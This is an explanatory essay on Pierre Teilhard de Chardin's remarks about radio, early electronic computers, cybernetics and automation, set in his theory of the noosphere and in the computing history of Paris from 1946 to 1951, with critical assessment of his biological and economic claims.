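# Teilhard de Chardin on computing machines, cybernetics and mechanized thought

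## Who Teilhard was and what he meant by the noosphere

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955) was a French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest. He believed that evolution has a direction and that its next stage is the union of humanity in a single layer of thought around the Earth, which he called the noosphere. In a few essays from his last decade, he described radio, television, automation and the first electronic computers as part of that layer. Writers on media, the Internet and artificial intelligence have quoted these short passages ever since. Computing was never his subject; he cited the machines as evidence for a theory of evolution that he had largely worked out by 1940.

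According to Cowell's *Chronology*, Teilhard joined the Jesuits in 1899, became a priest in 1911 and took a doctorate at the Sorbonne in 1922 with a thesis on early French mammals. He spent most of the years from 1926 to 1946 in China, where he worked as a geologist on dating Peking Man, the early human fossils from Zhoukoudian. He lived in Paris from May 1946 to July 1951, then moved to New York, where he died on Easter Sunday 1955.

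### From atoms to the Omega Point

Teilhard de Chardin's theory begins by ranking things by complexity. In *Life and the Planets*, a lecture he gave at the French Embassy in Peking in March 1945, he called a thing more complex when it has more parts and those parts are more tightly organized. A heap of sand and a star both have many parts, but Teilhard thought that neither had the internal links that make atoms, molecules, cells and animals real units. At the lower end he could rank these units roughly by size, from the simple elements through haemoglobin, with a molecular weight of 68,000, to duckweed, a tiny plant of some 4 × 10²⁰ atoms. He added that the ranking matches the order in which they appeared in the history of the universe.

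Nobody can count the atoms in an organism as complex as a mammal, and the number would mean little anyway, because the links between the parts matter more than the parts themselves. Teilhard therefore made what he called a change of variable. Under his law of complexity-consciousness, the two rise together, so one can judge an organism's complexity by its consciousness, and in practice by the development of its nervous system. Humans rank highest by this measure.

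Teilhard's only measure of an animal's complexity was its nervous system, which was also his only measure of its consciousness. An animal with a more developed brain therefore scores higher on both, whatever its inner life is like, so the law can hardly fail among animals. Fossils and anatomy show that brains have grown larger and more elaborate in some lines of descent, but the claim that experience rises in step with organization all the way up from matter is a philosophical thesis, not a finding. In *Pierre Teilhard de Chardin*, a largely sympathetic assessment, Vidal (2021) classes him as a panpsychist, someone who holds that all material things have some degree of mind. Vidal also finds the word "law" surprising here, since a scientific law ought to be robust, fruitful and universal.

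Reflection, for Teilhard, is the power of a mind to turn back on itself. He often repeated that an animal knows, but only a human being knows that he knows. In *The Formation of the Noosphere* (1947), he traced freedom of choice, foresight and planning to this power. He also credited it with reversing the pattern of evolution. In his account, the branches of the tree of life had specialized, split and spread apart like a fan before humans appeared. Because reflective creatures can communicate and combine, the human branches began to bend back towards one another, and then to cover the globe as one interwoven group.

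Part of this is observation. Humans are anatomically a small offshoot of the primates, yet they have spread as widely as whole classes of reptiles or mammals without splitting into separate species. Teilhard explained this by a "field of force" that draws reflective minds together, but he offered no way to detect or measure it. Trade, migration, conquest and intermarriage would account for the same facts.

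Teilhard called this interwoven group the noosphere. In the 1947 essay he defined it as an "envelope of thinking substance" outside and above the biosphere, the layer of living matter, and built the name from the Greek *noos*, mind. According to Vidal, he developed the idea with the philosopher Édouard Le Roy and in parallel with the Russian scientist Vladimir Vernadsky. In another 1947 essay, *The Human Rebound of Evolution and its Consequences*, he explained that the noosphere fills the same space as the biosphere but differs in structure, because life at large is diffuse and divergent while the noosphere gathers around a centre.

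Education is his clearest example of how it works. The biologist Jean Rostand had remarked that centuries of civilization have left human chromosomes unchanged, so that a newborn child is as helpless as one born a hundred thousand years ago. Teilhard granted this for the sake of argument, but replied that inheritance had moved outside the body, into language, schools, libraries, law and science, which together hold far more than chromosomes could. His argument was strong, and researchers now study cultural transmission as an evolutionary process in its own right, though Vidal notes that formal models of it only arrived in the 1980s.

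Teilhard also meant that humanity is a living body, with schools and libraries as its organ of heredity and machines, including the computers he mentioned in the same essay, as further organs. He warned that such comparisons turn childish without a real knowledge of biology, but he did not regard them as figures of speech. Readers can accept the idea of a shared and growing body of knowledge without accepting that humanity is an organism, and how they read much of the later passages depends on which idea they have in mind.

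Teilhard called the tightening of this layer planetization. Because the Earth has a closed surface, populations grow, and better communications extend each person's reach, people press upon one another and have to organize. He told his Peking audience that this was the third phase of a single process, in which molecules had combined into cells, cells into animals and humans, and humans were now combining into one planetary unit. The pressures were real in 1945, but the claim that they continue the chemistry of large molecules is an extrapolation, and he conceded that he could not compel anyone to accept it.

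Teilhard also raised the obvious objection that the most thoroughly collectivized nations of his time showed no visible rise in consciousness, and that many people saw the reverse. He answered that it was too early to judge the totalitarian experiments, and that any fault lay in how clumsily people had applied the principle of totalization. He held that true union had to come from sympathy, not coercion. This is attractive as ethics but weak as a defence of a scientific theory, because it lets him count every union that elevates people as support and dismiss every union that degrades them as badly done.

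The last step is the Omega Point, the centre on which human consciousness would finally converge. Teilhard argued for it in several ways. One argument is almost geometrical. A process that converges must converge on something or, as he put it in 1947, "Every cone has an apex." Another concerns motive. Beings who can foresee the death of their planet will stop striving if they expect everything to perish with it, so evolution, having produced such beings, must include a way for them to escape that end. He also argued from love, which he thought could unite all humanity only around a centre that was itself personal. The Peking lecture ends with what Teilhard called a hypothesis, that mankind will detach itself from the Earth to join Omega. Five years later, in *From the Pre-Human to the Ultra-Human*, he presented a final blaze of collective thought as the outcome he would choose "if I had to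 bet on it".

None of these arguments is evidence in the way a fossil is. The second infers what exists from what people need to keep going. Teilhard's religious faith underlies all of them, since he identified Omega with Christ. The biologist Julian Huxley, a close friend, praised him for linking science and religion through evolution. But Huxley found his way of joining the natural and the supernatural at Omega "incomprehensible", in a remark that Cowell quotes.

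### The direction of evolution

The whole sequence assumes orthogenesis, biologists' term for the idea that living things tend to evolve along a set line because of some inner drive. Teilhard used the word broadly to mean a set direction that offsets chance in heredity. In 1950 he wrote that scientists were gradually coming to agree on an orthogenetic view of animal evolution.

During the 1930s and 1940s biologists joined genetics to natural selection in what they call the modern synthesis. It explained long trends in the fossil record without orthogenesis, the idea that an inner drive directs evolution. In 1948 Ernst Mayr, one of the architects of the synthesis, objected in the journal *Nature* that the term orthogenesis implied a supernatural force. George Gaylord Simpson, whom Teilhard called a brilliant friend, attacked the idea in 1953 as a "mysterious inner force". Simpson was a palaeontologist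 like Teilhard, and by the received account, which Sepkoski (2018) re-examines in *The Unfinished Synthesis?*, his influence gave palaeontology its prominent role in the synthesis. Biologists have since abandoned orthogenesis. Teilhard held on to it, and Riggan, in *A Selected Bibliography of the Works of Teilhard de Chardin*, lists an essay in its defence from 1955, the year Teilhard died.

Teilhard accepted natural selection as the main factor in progress before humans appeared, and thought that invention had taken over since then. But he also believed that a special kind of attraction draws matter towards complex arrangements, an idea that has no place in modern biology.

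Vidal tries to salvage part of Teilhard's account. Complexity has increased over billions of years, and this trend can be described without supposing any pull from the future. Larger and better managed human groups, for instance, outcompeted smaller ones without a noosphere drawing them on. A trend can have a direction even when its details are unpredictable, just as rain on a mountain takes unpredictable paths but runs downhill. This seems a fair defence of trends, but it does not restore the guarantee Teilhard needed. Competition may favour bigger networks for a long time and then stop doing so, and those networks need not end in unity. Teilhard's confidence that the growth of machines was irresistible came from a part of his biology that has since been rejected.

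### Why most readers met him late

Teilhard's religious superiors kept most of this out of print while he lived. According to Cowell, a private paper on original sin had reached Rome by 1924, and the following year his provincial, the head of his Jesuit province, told him he would have to leave Paris. In 1927 the Jesuit authorities forbade publication of his devotional book *Le Milieu divin*. In 1944 he learned that Rome had refused *Le Phénomène humain*, his main statement of the theory. In August 1947 another provincial restricted him to strictly scientific publications, and in 1948 the order refused to let him take a chair at the Collège de France.

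Some essays were still published. The Jesuit review *Études* printed *Life and the Planets* in May 1946, *The Formation of the Noosphere* came out in 1947, and *From the Pre-Human to the Ultra-Human* appeared in the *Almanach des Sciences* for 1951. Many more stayed in typescript. Riggan marks with an asterisk the pieces that Teilhard did not prepare for commercial publication. One of them is a 1947 essay on the place of technology in human biology, which was not published until 1963.

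In July 1951, shortly before leaving Paris, Teilhard made Jeanne Mortier his literary executor. *Le Phénomène humain* came out in December 1955, eight months after his death, and a long series of volumes followed. Four of the volumes contain the passages on machines. The Holy Office, the Vatican department responsible for doctrine, ordered his books out of Catholic libraries and bookshops in 1957, and in 1962 it issued a formal warning of "grave errors" without listing them.

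| Volume | First French edition | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| *The Appearance of Man* | 1956 | 1966 |
| *Man's Place in Nature* | 1956, under another title; 1963 in the collected works | 1966 |
| *The Future of Man* | 1959 | 1964 |
| *Activation of Energy* | 1963 | 1970 |

Americans who read about electronic computers in *The Future of Man* in 1964 were reading a text from 1947, when France did not have a single one. By 1964, computers were ordinary equipment in large companies.

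### What Paris knew about computers, 1946–1951

Teilhard was still in Peking in mid-February 1946, when the US War Department (1946) announced ENIAC, built at the University of Pennsylvania, as the first all-electronic general-purpose computer and called it a "mathematical robot". A companion War Department release, *Physical Aspects, Operation of ENIAC Are Described* (1946), listed its weight as 30 tons and its electronic tubes as 18,000, compared with ten in an average radio. The story made the front page of *The New York Times* (Computer History Museum, *The New York Times ENIAC article*).

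*La machine à gouverner* (Triclot, 2010) describes how France's national research agency, the CNRS, set up a computing institute in 1946 and put the engineer Louis Couffignal in charge of one of its two laboratories. Couffignal toured the American projects and concluded that their approach was wrong. He modelled his own machine on an office of human calculators working in parallel, with no large memory and no stored program. The CNRS project failed in 1952. The popular science magazine *Atomes* ran an article on "electronic brains" in 1947 and one by Couffignal in 1948. Teilhard also held a CNRS post from 1947, in a quite different field.

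The American mathematician Norbert Wiener later introduced the word "cybernetics" in his book *Cybernetics*, published on 22 October 1948, as the name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system compares the result of its action with its aim and corrects the difference, as a thermostat does with temperature. Wiener had formed his ideas during the Second World War while working on devices to predict the path of an aircraft under fire. Segal (2009) notes that Wiener also designed the theory so that it could apply to the government of societies.

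Cybernetics reached Paris unusually early. Wiener agreed to write *Cybernetics* after meeting a Paris publisher in 1947, and the French and American editions came out together, both in English. French readers then took some years to settle on a vocabulary. Johnson, in *‘French’ Cybernetics*, finds that the early popularizers fitted the new science into an older French and European history, and that "control" and "feedback" were translated by several different French words. Teilhard's 1947 essay mentioning computers preceded Wiener's book, so it cannot be a response to the book.

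On 28 December 1948, *Le Monde* published a long article on Wiener's book titled "Vers la machine à gouverner", or "Towards the governing machine". Its author, Dominique Dubarle, was a Dominican friar and philosopher trained in mathematical logic. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints the text. Dubarle saw that calculation was only one use of the new machines, and he grouped them with devices that could sort the world's libraries, run a postal bank or play chess. He wrote that all of them gather and process information to reach knowledge or a decision. He compared their circuits to neurons and their relays to synapses, and judged the machines probably more important than the atomic bomb.

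Dubarle then imagined a machine that collects data on markets and opinion, predicts how people will react, and works out the best policy. A state that owned one would be the best-informed player in every game, and could leave everyone else to choose between ruin and cooperation without using force. Dubarle doubted that this was close, because people change the rules as they react to results, and pollsters had just misjudged President Truman's election. He thought prediction would become stable only if the masses stayed sufficiently unaware or willingly submitted to a few leaders. Dubarle thought a calculated unity of the planet pointed to a political Leviathan, while Teilhard, in the same years and the same city, expected the tightening of the planet to deepen each person's awareness.

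Teilhard's 1950 essay on the phases of a living planet shows no sign of Wiener or Dubarle, but by then cybernetics was hard for an educated Parisian to miss. A circle had formed to study it, with Wiener and the physicist Louis de Broglie as patrons. In September 1950 the Catholic-leaning review *Esprit* devoted an issue to it. Triclot shows that Dubarle backed away from his own alarm in that issue, writing that the means for scientific government had barely begun to exist. In 1951 Couffignal brought Wiener and other leading cyberneticians to Paris for a congress on calculating machines and human thought.

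## Radio, television and electronic computers in the 1947 essay

Teilhard devoted a single sentence to computers in *The Formation of the Noosphere*, after a long argument about biology. The essay appeared in the Louvain journal *Revue des Questions Scientifiques* in January 1947. Pierre Charles, a Belgian Jesuit and friend of Teilhard's, added a note assuring readers that the theory took nothing away from theology. Vidal (2021), in the line-by-line commentary *Teilhard's Formation of the Noosphere*, interprets the note as protection against religious critics.

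The sentence comes from a part of the essay that Teilhard called the anatomy of the noosphere. Fagot-Largeault (2009), in *La noosphère et le World Wide Web*, quotes his opening question of how to get beyond metaphor without making humanity into "une sorte de grand animal vivant" (a kind of great living animal). He then discussed three organs in turn, which he called the apparatus of heredity, the mechanical apparatus and the cerebral apparatus.

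### From the limb to the world machine

Heredity, which Teilhard thought had passed from the chromosomes to education, sets the pattern for the other two. He wrote that a baboon born in captivity blunders badly when set free because it has had no chance to learn from other baboons, while a young otter put into water knows at once what to do. Humans depend even more than baboons on learning from others. He drew two words from this, "exteriorization" and "enrichment", and asked his readers to remember them when he came to machines. Many people can share and add to whatever leaves the individual body. He also wrote that education preserves knowledge infallibly, which the loss of most ancient literature disproves.

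Teilhard's account of machines starts from Le Roy's idea that other animals turn their own bodies into tools. Paws become pincers, hooves, shovels or wings, and each change commits the animal to one way of life. Humans kept an unspecialized body with hands and made their tools out of other materials, so they could gain any amount of mechanical power without giving up their freedom to do something else. Teilhard also cited a 1932 essay by Jacques Lafitte on the science of machines for the view that tools, once separate from the body, develop a sort of life of their own, in which passive machines lead to active ones and active ones to automatic ones. Teilhard did not define these three types, but Vidal suggests a shovel, an engine and a computer as examples.

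Teilhard presented all of this as already well known, but he thought others had missed that mechanization is collective. One person may invent a tool, but everybody soon adopts it. No one now invents alone either, since the locomotive, the dynamo, the aeroplane, the cinema and the radio each depended on a stock of existing machines. He concluded that all the machines on Earth tend to form one mechanism, a network around the globe. *Évolution technique et progrès humain selon Teilhard de Chardin* (Ebacher, 1970) quotes the French phrase as "seule grande Machine organisée". In his view, the first tool was an appendage of one body, and the machines that developed from it now form an envelope that belongs to all humanity.

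The first two steps hold up fairly well. Vidal mentions exceptions, such as gunpowder, which spread slowly, but finds them small on the evolutionary timescale Teilhard had in mind. The conclusion that machines form a unity is weaker. Machines do depend on one another, since a dynamo needs copper wire, steel and machine tools, but the plants and animals of a forest also depend on one another without forming a single organism. The power stations, railways and radio sets of 1947 had no common control and mostly no physical connection. Teilhard got from mutual dependence to unity by assuming that machines bend inward as he thought the branches of humanity did. That step can only convince readers who already accept his "field of force" among human beings.

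### Radio and the reach of each person

In the third part, on the cerebral apparatus, Teilhard wrote that machines both free people from physical work and help bring minds together into a collective consciousness. His examples of the second service were radio and television, electronic computers, and the electron microscope, which had extended sight down to large molecules. In Ebacher's reconstruction, industrial machinery serves as humanity's hands and communications as its nerves, while calculating machines and instruments of investigation help make up its brain.

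Teilhard's 1947 essay first discusses radio and television, which he wrote "already link us all" in an "etherized" universal consciousness. He made a similar point in *The Phenomenon of Man* (*Le Phénomène humain*, 1955). According to Ebacher, he wrote that book in 1938–40 and revised it in 1947–48, so its radio passage probably predates the essay, though he may have touched it up afterwards. The passage begins with the railway, the car and the aeroplane, which had extended each person's physical influence from a few miles to hundreds of leagues. Better still, in Teilhard's view, was "the prodigious biological event represented by the discovery of electro-magnetic waves", in the English text that the Canadian media theorist McLuhan (1961) quoted in *The Humanities in the Electronic Age*. Teilhard wrote that radio now makes every individual present everywhere at once, "actively and passively".

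The English version ends with each person present in every corner of the earth. The French, given in Bautier's *L'internet comme cerveau mondial* (2003), ends with the stronger phrase "coextensif à la Terre" (coextensive with the Earth). Teilhard used the same term in the 1947 essay, writing that the scope of each "human molecule" was becoming coextensive with the surface of the globe. He meant it almost geometrically, and used the physics of radio as a premise for planetization: once each person's reach covers the planet, it overlaps with everyone else's.

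Teilhard's premise was only half true when he wrote it. Anyone with a receiver could be passively present to distant events, but only someone with a transmitter could be actively present, and very few people had one. Broadcasting connects one studio to many homes but, unlike the telephone, does not connect the homes to one another. Television was an even weaker example, since France had only one television transmitter in 1947, in Paris. He was using the present tense for a development still under way, a habit that makes these passages sound more prophetic than they were.

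He also thought that radio and television might anticipate direct communication between brains by telepathy, and near the end of the essay he expected telepathy to become general and normal. Vidal remarks that scientists did not yet ridicule the idea. One English version has the "inter-communication" of brains, while the one Vidal reprints has their "syntonization", the radio engineers' term for tuning two circuits to the same frequency. On that wording, telepathy would be a kind of radio without the apparatus. No experiment has established telepathy, but the argument about communications depends little on it.

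The comparison with nerves was not new either. Bautier opens with an 1868 speech in which the French politician Adolphe Thiers told the legislature that telegraph lines were turning the planet into a sort of living being, able to feel whatever happened on its surface. He added that this being would have as many heads as there were civilized peoples. Eighty years later, Teilhard could point to better equipment and had a theory of evolution that let him take the image literally.

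### The sentence on computers

After radio and television, Teilhard turned to "the insidious growth of those astonishing electronic computers" (in Norman Denny's translation). In the essay he added only that these machines pulse with signals at a rate of hundreds of thousands a second, relieve our brains of tedious and exhausting work, increase the neglected factor of "speed of thought", and are preparing a revolution in research.

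"Computers" is Denny's word. The modern French term, *ordinateur*, dates from 1955, when the Latin scholar Jacques Perret proposed it to IBM France, so Teilhard cannot have used it in this sense in 1947. Ebacher, who worked from the French edition, paraphrases the passage with "machines à calculer" (calculating machines). The difference affects how people read Teilhard, because by the 1960s a computer was a machine that handled many kinds of information, whereas a calculating machine did sums.

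"Insidious" is harder to interpret. Ebacher's paraphrase omits the adjective, and the version that Vidal reprints matches Denny's sentence word for word, so it provides no independent evidence of the French wording. The word most likely means here that the machines were advancing before most people had noticed. In English it suggests a hidden threat, but Teilhard called the machines astonishing and welcomed everything he expected of them.

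The signal rate is the only detail in the sentence that can be checked. ENIAC's clock ran at 100,000 pulses a second, and an addition took 20 pulses, so it could do 5,000 additions a second. Taken literally, "hundreds of thousands" is too high by a factor of two or more, but it has the right order of magnitude. It also rules out the older calculators built from electrical relays, which take thousandths of a second to switch. The essay appeared in January 1947, so it must have been finished by the end of 1946, when ENIAC was the only working general-purpose electronic computer. Teilhard did not name ENIAC, but he had probably read about it in the press after his return to Paris and remembered the number of pulses instead of the number of additions. No document ties him to any particular report.

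Teilhard's point that computers relieve the brain of tedious work repeats his argument about tools. Because people can make shovels, their hands don't have to become shovels and stay free for other things, and a machine that does long division frees the brain in the same way. Elsewhere in the essay he compared this to how digestion and the body's other automatic functions leave a person free to reason. The idea also fits the purpose of ENIAC, which the US Army paid for to calculate artillery tables, work previously done by rooms full of people with desk calculators.

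When he wrote of the "speed of thought", Teilhard moved from the speed of signals to the speed of thinking without any argument. Setting up ENIAC for a new problem meant resetting switches and cables by hand and could take days, so its pulse rate was a poor guide to how fast a scientist could think with its help. The claim is easier to defend if it is about the pace of research. Research often alternates between a guess and a calculation that tests it, and when the calculation takes months, the scientist has to wait. A machine that does the calculation in a day lets the scientist make the next guess sooner, even though nobody thinks any faster. In this sense the claim was right, and so was the prediction that followed from it. In 1950 meteorologists used ENIAC to make the first computer weather forecasts, which nobody could have worked out by hand in time.

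Vidal thinks Teilhard was prescient but underestimated computers, because they went on to change society as a whole as well as research. He also finds that Teilhard put networks and computers in the same paragraph without explicitly linking them. The essay describes networks for broadcasting and computers for calculating, but no computer in it sends anything to another. Steinhart (2008) notes in *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism* that some people still credit Teilhard with first envisioning the Internet.

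Teilhard wrote that computers relieve and quicken the brains of the people who use them. He did not write that the computers themselves think. The "stupendous thinking machine" he mentioned later in the essay, in an argument about unemployment and research, is the noosphere as a whole.

### The super-Brain

Teilhard knew that some philosophers dismissed these inventions as commercial machines for people in a hurry. He replied that they failed to see that the instruments together amounted to "a particular kind of super-Brain". He was comparing the hundreds of millions of people who think collectively to the nerve cells of one brain, which made humanity "a Brain of brains". He cited a 1940 lecture by Julian Huxley as evidence that reputable biologists took the comparison seriously.

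Teilhard conceded two large differences between the collective brain and an individual one. In an individual brain, thought arises from nerve fibres that do not think, whereas each unit of the collective brain is already "an autonomous center of reflection". And no centre of superhuman consciousness had yet appeared that related to human minds as a person's "I" relates to the cells of the brain. A brain is remarkable because it produces a mind from parts that have none. Without that feature or an "I", the collective brain is a large number of minds in communication. An ant colony is more like a brain. Fagot-Largeault quotes the biologist Edward O. Wilson, who in 1984 called the whole society of a leafcutter colony its brain and the workers a crude analogue of nerve cells. An ant can fill that role because so little goes on inside it, and Teilhard did not want human beings to be like that.

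Following the philosopher Mary Hesse, Vidal sorts the relations in an analogy into positive ones, which hold in both domains, negative ones, which hold in only one, and neutral ones, which are still untested. He counts the consciousness of the individual units as negative and the huge number of parts as positive, but warns that a large number of parts does not guarantee interaction, hierarchy or control. He is also unsure what would correspond to the brain's mixture of local activity and central command. Teilhard declared the resemblances "so numerous, and so compelling" that they could not be chance, yet he listed few of them. Most of what he had in mind would count as neutral in Hesse's scheme, and he left the testing to others.

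Vidal's best example for the analogy is a later one, the World Wide Web. Tim Berners-Lee drew on the brain's capacity for free association when he designed it, so any resemblance between the web and a brain is partly deliberate. A comparison can become truer when people act on it, but this does not support Teilhard's own claim, since he thought the likeness came from evolution and would have arisen whatever anyone believed about it.

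Vidal observes that animals evolved brains to move about in their environment and that the Earth has no comparable need, which is a further difficulty for Teilhard's super-Brain. Huxley, in his introduction to *The Phenomenon of Man*, held that mind requires an organization that can take in information about itself and the outside world, combine it, and use it to direct action. Humanity takes in and combines information through its instruments, libraries and research teams, but it seldom acts on it as a single body. States, companies and churches act, often against one another. Teilhard himself wrote in the same essay that humanity was divided into two great blocs, and his super-Brain would have no common will until they merged, as he thought they inevitably would.

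Teilhard closed by arguing that heredity, machinery and mind form a coherent whole that works, and he took this as definite proof that the comparison with an organism was valid. This does not prove it, because a postal service is also a coherent whole that works without being an organism.

### The quarrel with Simpson

The brain analogy also had a political history. Bautier describes two French books of 1895 that used it to justify rule by an elite. In one, Jean Izoulet compared a society's thinkers to the brain's sensitive cells and concluded that they should direct everyone else. In the other, Henry Bérenger proposed a "noocratie", a government of superior minds. Teilhard's collective brain includes everyone who thinks and has no ruling part, at least for the present, so it supports neither argument. But it does place the whole above its members, and that was enough to alarm people in the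 1940s.

One of them was Simpson, the later critic of orthogenesis. Teilhard referred to Simpson's 1941 article, *The Role of the Individual in Evolution*, and attributed to him the cry "Everything for the individual!", which Teilhard called an outburst of anti-totalitarian fervour. Teilhard conceded that no superhuman centre of consciousness existed, but he argued that minds working together achieve things that no single member of the group could. His examples were the ideas of the atom, organic time and evolution, which no one person could have worked out or could master completely, though everyone shares in the wider view of the world they opened up. He called this a synthesis, not merely a heap of individual contributions. He concluded that everything begins with the individual but reaches its fulfilment at a higher level.

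This is a convincing description of science, and Simpson could have accepted it. The theory of evolution he helped to build came from geneticists, naturalists and palaeontologists who could not have produced it separately. But the slogan that Teilhard attributed to him is about whom social life is for, and Teilhard replied with an account of how people produce ideas. A laboratory can make a discovery that none of its members could have made alone and still exist for the sake of people. To show that individuals find their fulfilment in the collective, Teilhard would have needed some subject at the higher level for whom the ideas were fulfilled, and he had just conceded that there was none.

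## Automation, research and cybernetics in the essays of 1947 to 1955

Teilhard also valued research because he thought it would occupy the people whose jobs machines were taking. He argued that machines free people's hands and therefore their minds, and that the energy of those minds should go into organized research. Ebacher traces Teilhard's remarks on unemployment back to 1933 and finds almost all of them linked to passages on research. Teilhard therefore began making this argument in the worst years of the Depression, before the electronic computer existed.

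### Unemployment as a good sign

In his 1947 essay on the noosphere, Teilhard asked whether the pressures behind planetization would end with people stifling one another. He answered that the pressure had an outlet, of which unemployment was the first sign. Machines had put tens of millions of people out of work, and economists were dismayed that the economy turned away the labour they offered it, "as though the machine they devised were working to defeat their purpose". Teilhard advised them to look to biology, where life had always advanced by leaving routine tasks to mechanisms. He added that the economists themselves could sit and calculate only because a well-organized society gave them the strength and leisure for it. He concluded that putting the unemployed back into the machine would be "a biological absurdity".

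Teilhard imagined a reader asking how anyone could channel the released energy while it was so crude and unformed, and he pointed to research. Earlier generations had produced a few isolated inquirers, whom he called almost abnormal, but by 1947 hundreds of thousands of research workers were organized in teams. He thought that research had been a luxury until recently and was becoming humanity's principal function, so people should devote their leisure to "a general and concerted effort of vision". In the next sentence he calls the noosphere "a stupendous thinking machine".

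The machine Teilhard described was humanity organized as one great laboratory. Research workers do the thinking in it, and computers are only part of its equipment.

He gave a shorter version of the argument on 16 January 1947, in a Paris talk that became *The Place of Technology in a General Biology of Mankind* (1947). He began by asking whether industry was a dead weight on humanity, like the overgrown tusks of the great elephants or the huge shells of molluscs, and answered that it was not. He applied his law of complexity-consciousness to humanity as a whole, which he compared to an ellipse with technical organization at one focus and consciousness at the other. Following the philosopher Henri Bergson, he denied any real difference between technology and life, since every organism is in some sense an invention. Unemployment worried economists, he said, but a biologist would find it perfectly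 natural, because "every pair of hands freed means a brain freed for thought". He granted that the process was still immature.

### From the factory to the laboratory

Most economists blame the mass unemployment of the 1930s mainly on a collapse in demand and only partly on machines. Teilhard wrote about it in the present tense, although by 1947 it had largely ended in the United States and France, the two countries he knew best in his last years. American unemployment was about 4 per cent, and France was recruiting workers abroad for its reconstruction.

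There was already some evidence on whether freeing people from manual work frees their minds. In *Marienthal* (1933), the sociologists Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel described an Austrian village whose textile mill had closed. The villagers had more time to read, and the workers' library had stopped charging for loans, yet borrowing fell by about half between 1929 and 1931. People also took less part in politics and clubs. The extra free time did not make up for losing their wages or their daily routine.

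Teilhard's argument that machines free people for research holds up better over centuries. A society in which nearly everyone has to farm can support very few scientists, and mechanized farming is one reason modern societies can support so many. Teilhard was also right that research would grow. UNESCO estimated that the world had the equivalent of nearly nine million full-time researchers in 2018, though this was little more than one person in a thousand. Universities trained them, mostly when they were young, and governments and companies paid them. Most of the labour that machines released from farms and factories went into offices, shops, schools and hospitals.

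Teilhard came closest to facing the difficulty in *The Phyletic Structure of the Human Group* (1951), an essay he wrote for Julian Huxley. He thought machines were about to leave people abruptly idle. In his view, the energy that machines released came mainly from the working class and appeared "in a raw state". He asked how a man can "pass quickly from manual labor to work with his head and his heart". He called this a delicate and vital problem for his generation, but said the essay was not the place to discuss it and turned to the general direction in which he thought things were heading.

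Teilhard considered three uses for the free energy: amusement and gardening, war, or research. He thought the facts favoured research, because war and peace both stimulate it and each success leads to more of it. This is a fair account of why governments pay for laboratories, but it doesn't explain how a weaver who had lost his job could come to work in one. Teilhard also presented his low opinion of gardening as a finding of biology, though it is a judgement about how people ought to live. Having decided which way nature was going, he dismissed any attempt to slow mechanization as impossible, and did not ask whether a slower pace would give workers time to retrain.

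Ebacher, a sympathetic reader, finds this optimism naive at times. He writes that Teilhard almost made a point of ignoring the great miseries that came with technical and social change, and that he nearly always interpreted wars, totalitarian regimes and unemployment favourably. Ebacher explains this by saying that Teilhard cared more about technology's long-term direction than about how people were living with it. That accounts for the omission, but the argument is still flawed, because the people he expected to become researchers were the ones living with the technology.

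### Cybernetics and the work of the brain

Teilhard had already mentioned cybernetics in *Man's Place in Nature* (1966), written in 1949, where he described electronic machines as the starting point and the hope of the "young science of cybernetics". He wrote that they reinforce and multiply our mental power to calculate and combine, and he expected advances as astonishing as those optics had brought to sight. On this view a computer greatly extends what the brain can do, much as a telescope extends the sight of the person looking through it but cannot see by itself.

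In the 1951 essay, Teilhard wrote that mechanism had first taken over and multiplied physical effort and was now beginning "to assume the same functions in the mental domain". He welcomed cybernetics for its "prodigious possibilities of automatic combination and communication". Of his remarks on computing, these come nearest to the idea that a machine might do a person's mental work.

It also creates a problem for his answer to unemployment, which was that displaced workers would move from manual to mental work. If machines take over mental work as well, fewer such jobs will be left, and someone has to explain which ones. Teilhard probably assumed that machines would do the routine part and leave discovery to people, as his 1947 remark on computers suggests. But he gave no reason why machines should stop there, and routine mental work would be the easiest kind for a worker with little schooling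 to enter.

In *Cybernetics* (1948), Norbert Wiener wrote that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm and that the second would devalue the human brain, at least for simple and routine decisions. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), written for the general public, he called the automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor". He argued that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept its terms, and so predicted unemployment that would make the Depression look like "a pleasant joke". He expected the new machines to be in wide use within ten to twenty years, and thought they would replace clerks as readily as factory workers.

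Wiener's forecast was also wrong, since unemployment in the United States and western Europe stayed low by the standards of the 1930s for the next two decades. He shared part of Teilhard's hope, because he thought it degrading to use a human being for work that needs only a fraction of a human brain. But Wiener asked how people would live once nobody wanted to buy their labour, and he took the question to trade union leaders. Teilhard compared the released energy to rising sap and left others to decide on the "suitable measures" for directing it.

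Morowitz, Schmitz-Moormann and Salmon (2005) write in *Teilhard's Two Energies* that Teilhard read *Cybernetics* in 1951 and that it strengthened his interest in information as a part of evolution. He had worried for years about an apparent conflict between physics and biology. Under the second law of thermodynamics, an isolated system tends towards disorder, yet evolution has produced increasingly organized creatures. The two are compatible because living things use energy from the sun and create more disorder elsewhere than they remove from themselves, but Teilhard wanted a deeper answer. He proposed that all energy is fundamentally psychic and has two components. Tangential energy, the kind physicists measure, links a thing to others of the same complexity. Radial energy draws it towards greater complexity and consciousness.

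Teilhard looked for support in cybernetics. In *Sens philosophique et portée pratique de la Cybernétique* (1951), the physicist Louis de Broglie called the field fashionable and hard to define but thought it might bring new ideas to physics, physiology, psychology and perhaps sociology. De Broglie published another article on cybernetics in July 1953, and Teilhard cited it later that year in his essay *The Activation of Human Energy*. Teilhard suspected, with the caution "if I understand them correctly", that de Broglie and another physicist, Léon Brillouin, were moving towards his own view that the inner energy of unification is the true energy and physical energy only its surface.

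Morowitz and colleagues argue that later physics proved his intuition right. They begin with the Gibbs free energy, G, the energy available to drive a chemical process at constant temperature and pressure. Its change is

ΔG = ΔH − TΔS,

where H is the enthalpy, whose change measures the heat exchanged, T is the temperature and S is the entropy, a measure of disorder. Entropy depends on the probability p of each microscopic state the system could be in:

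S = −k Σ p log p,

with k a constant. Claude Shannon's 1948 measure of the information in a message has the same form. In 1957 the physicist E. T. Jaynes showed that entropy is proportional to the information an observer lacks about the exact microscopic state when he knows only large-scale quantities such as temperature. Free energy therefore has one component that concerns heat and another that concerns information, which Morowitz and colleagues describe as "bordering on the noetic", that is, on the mental.

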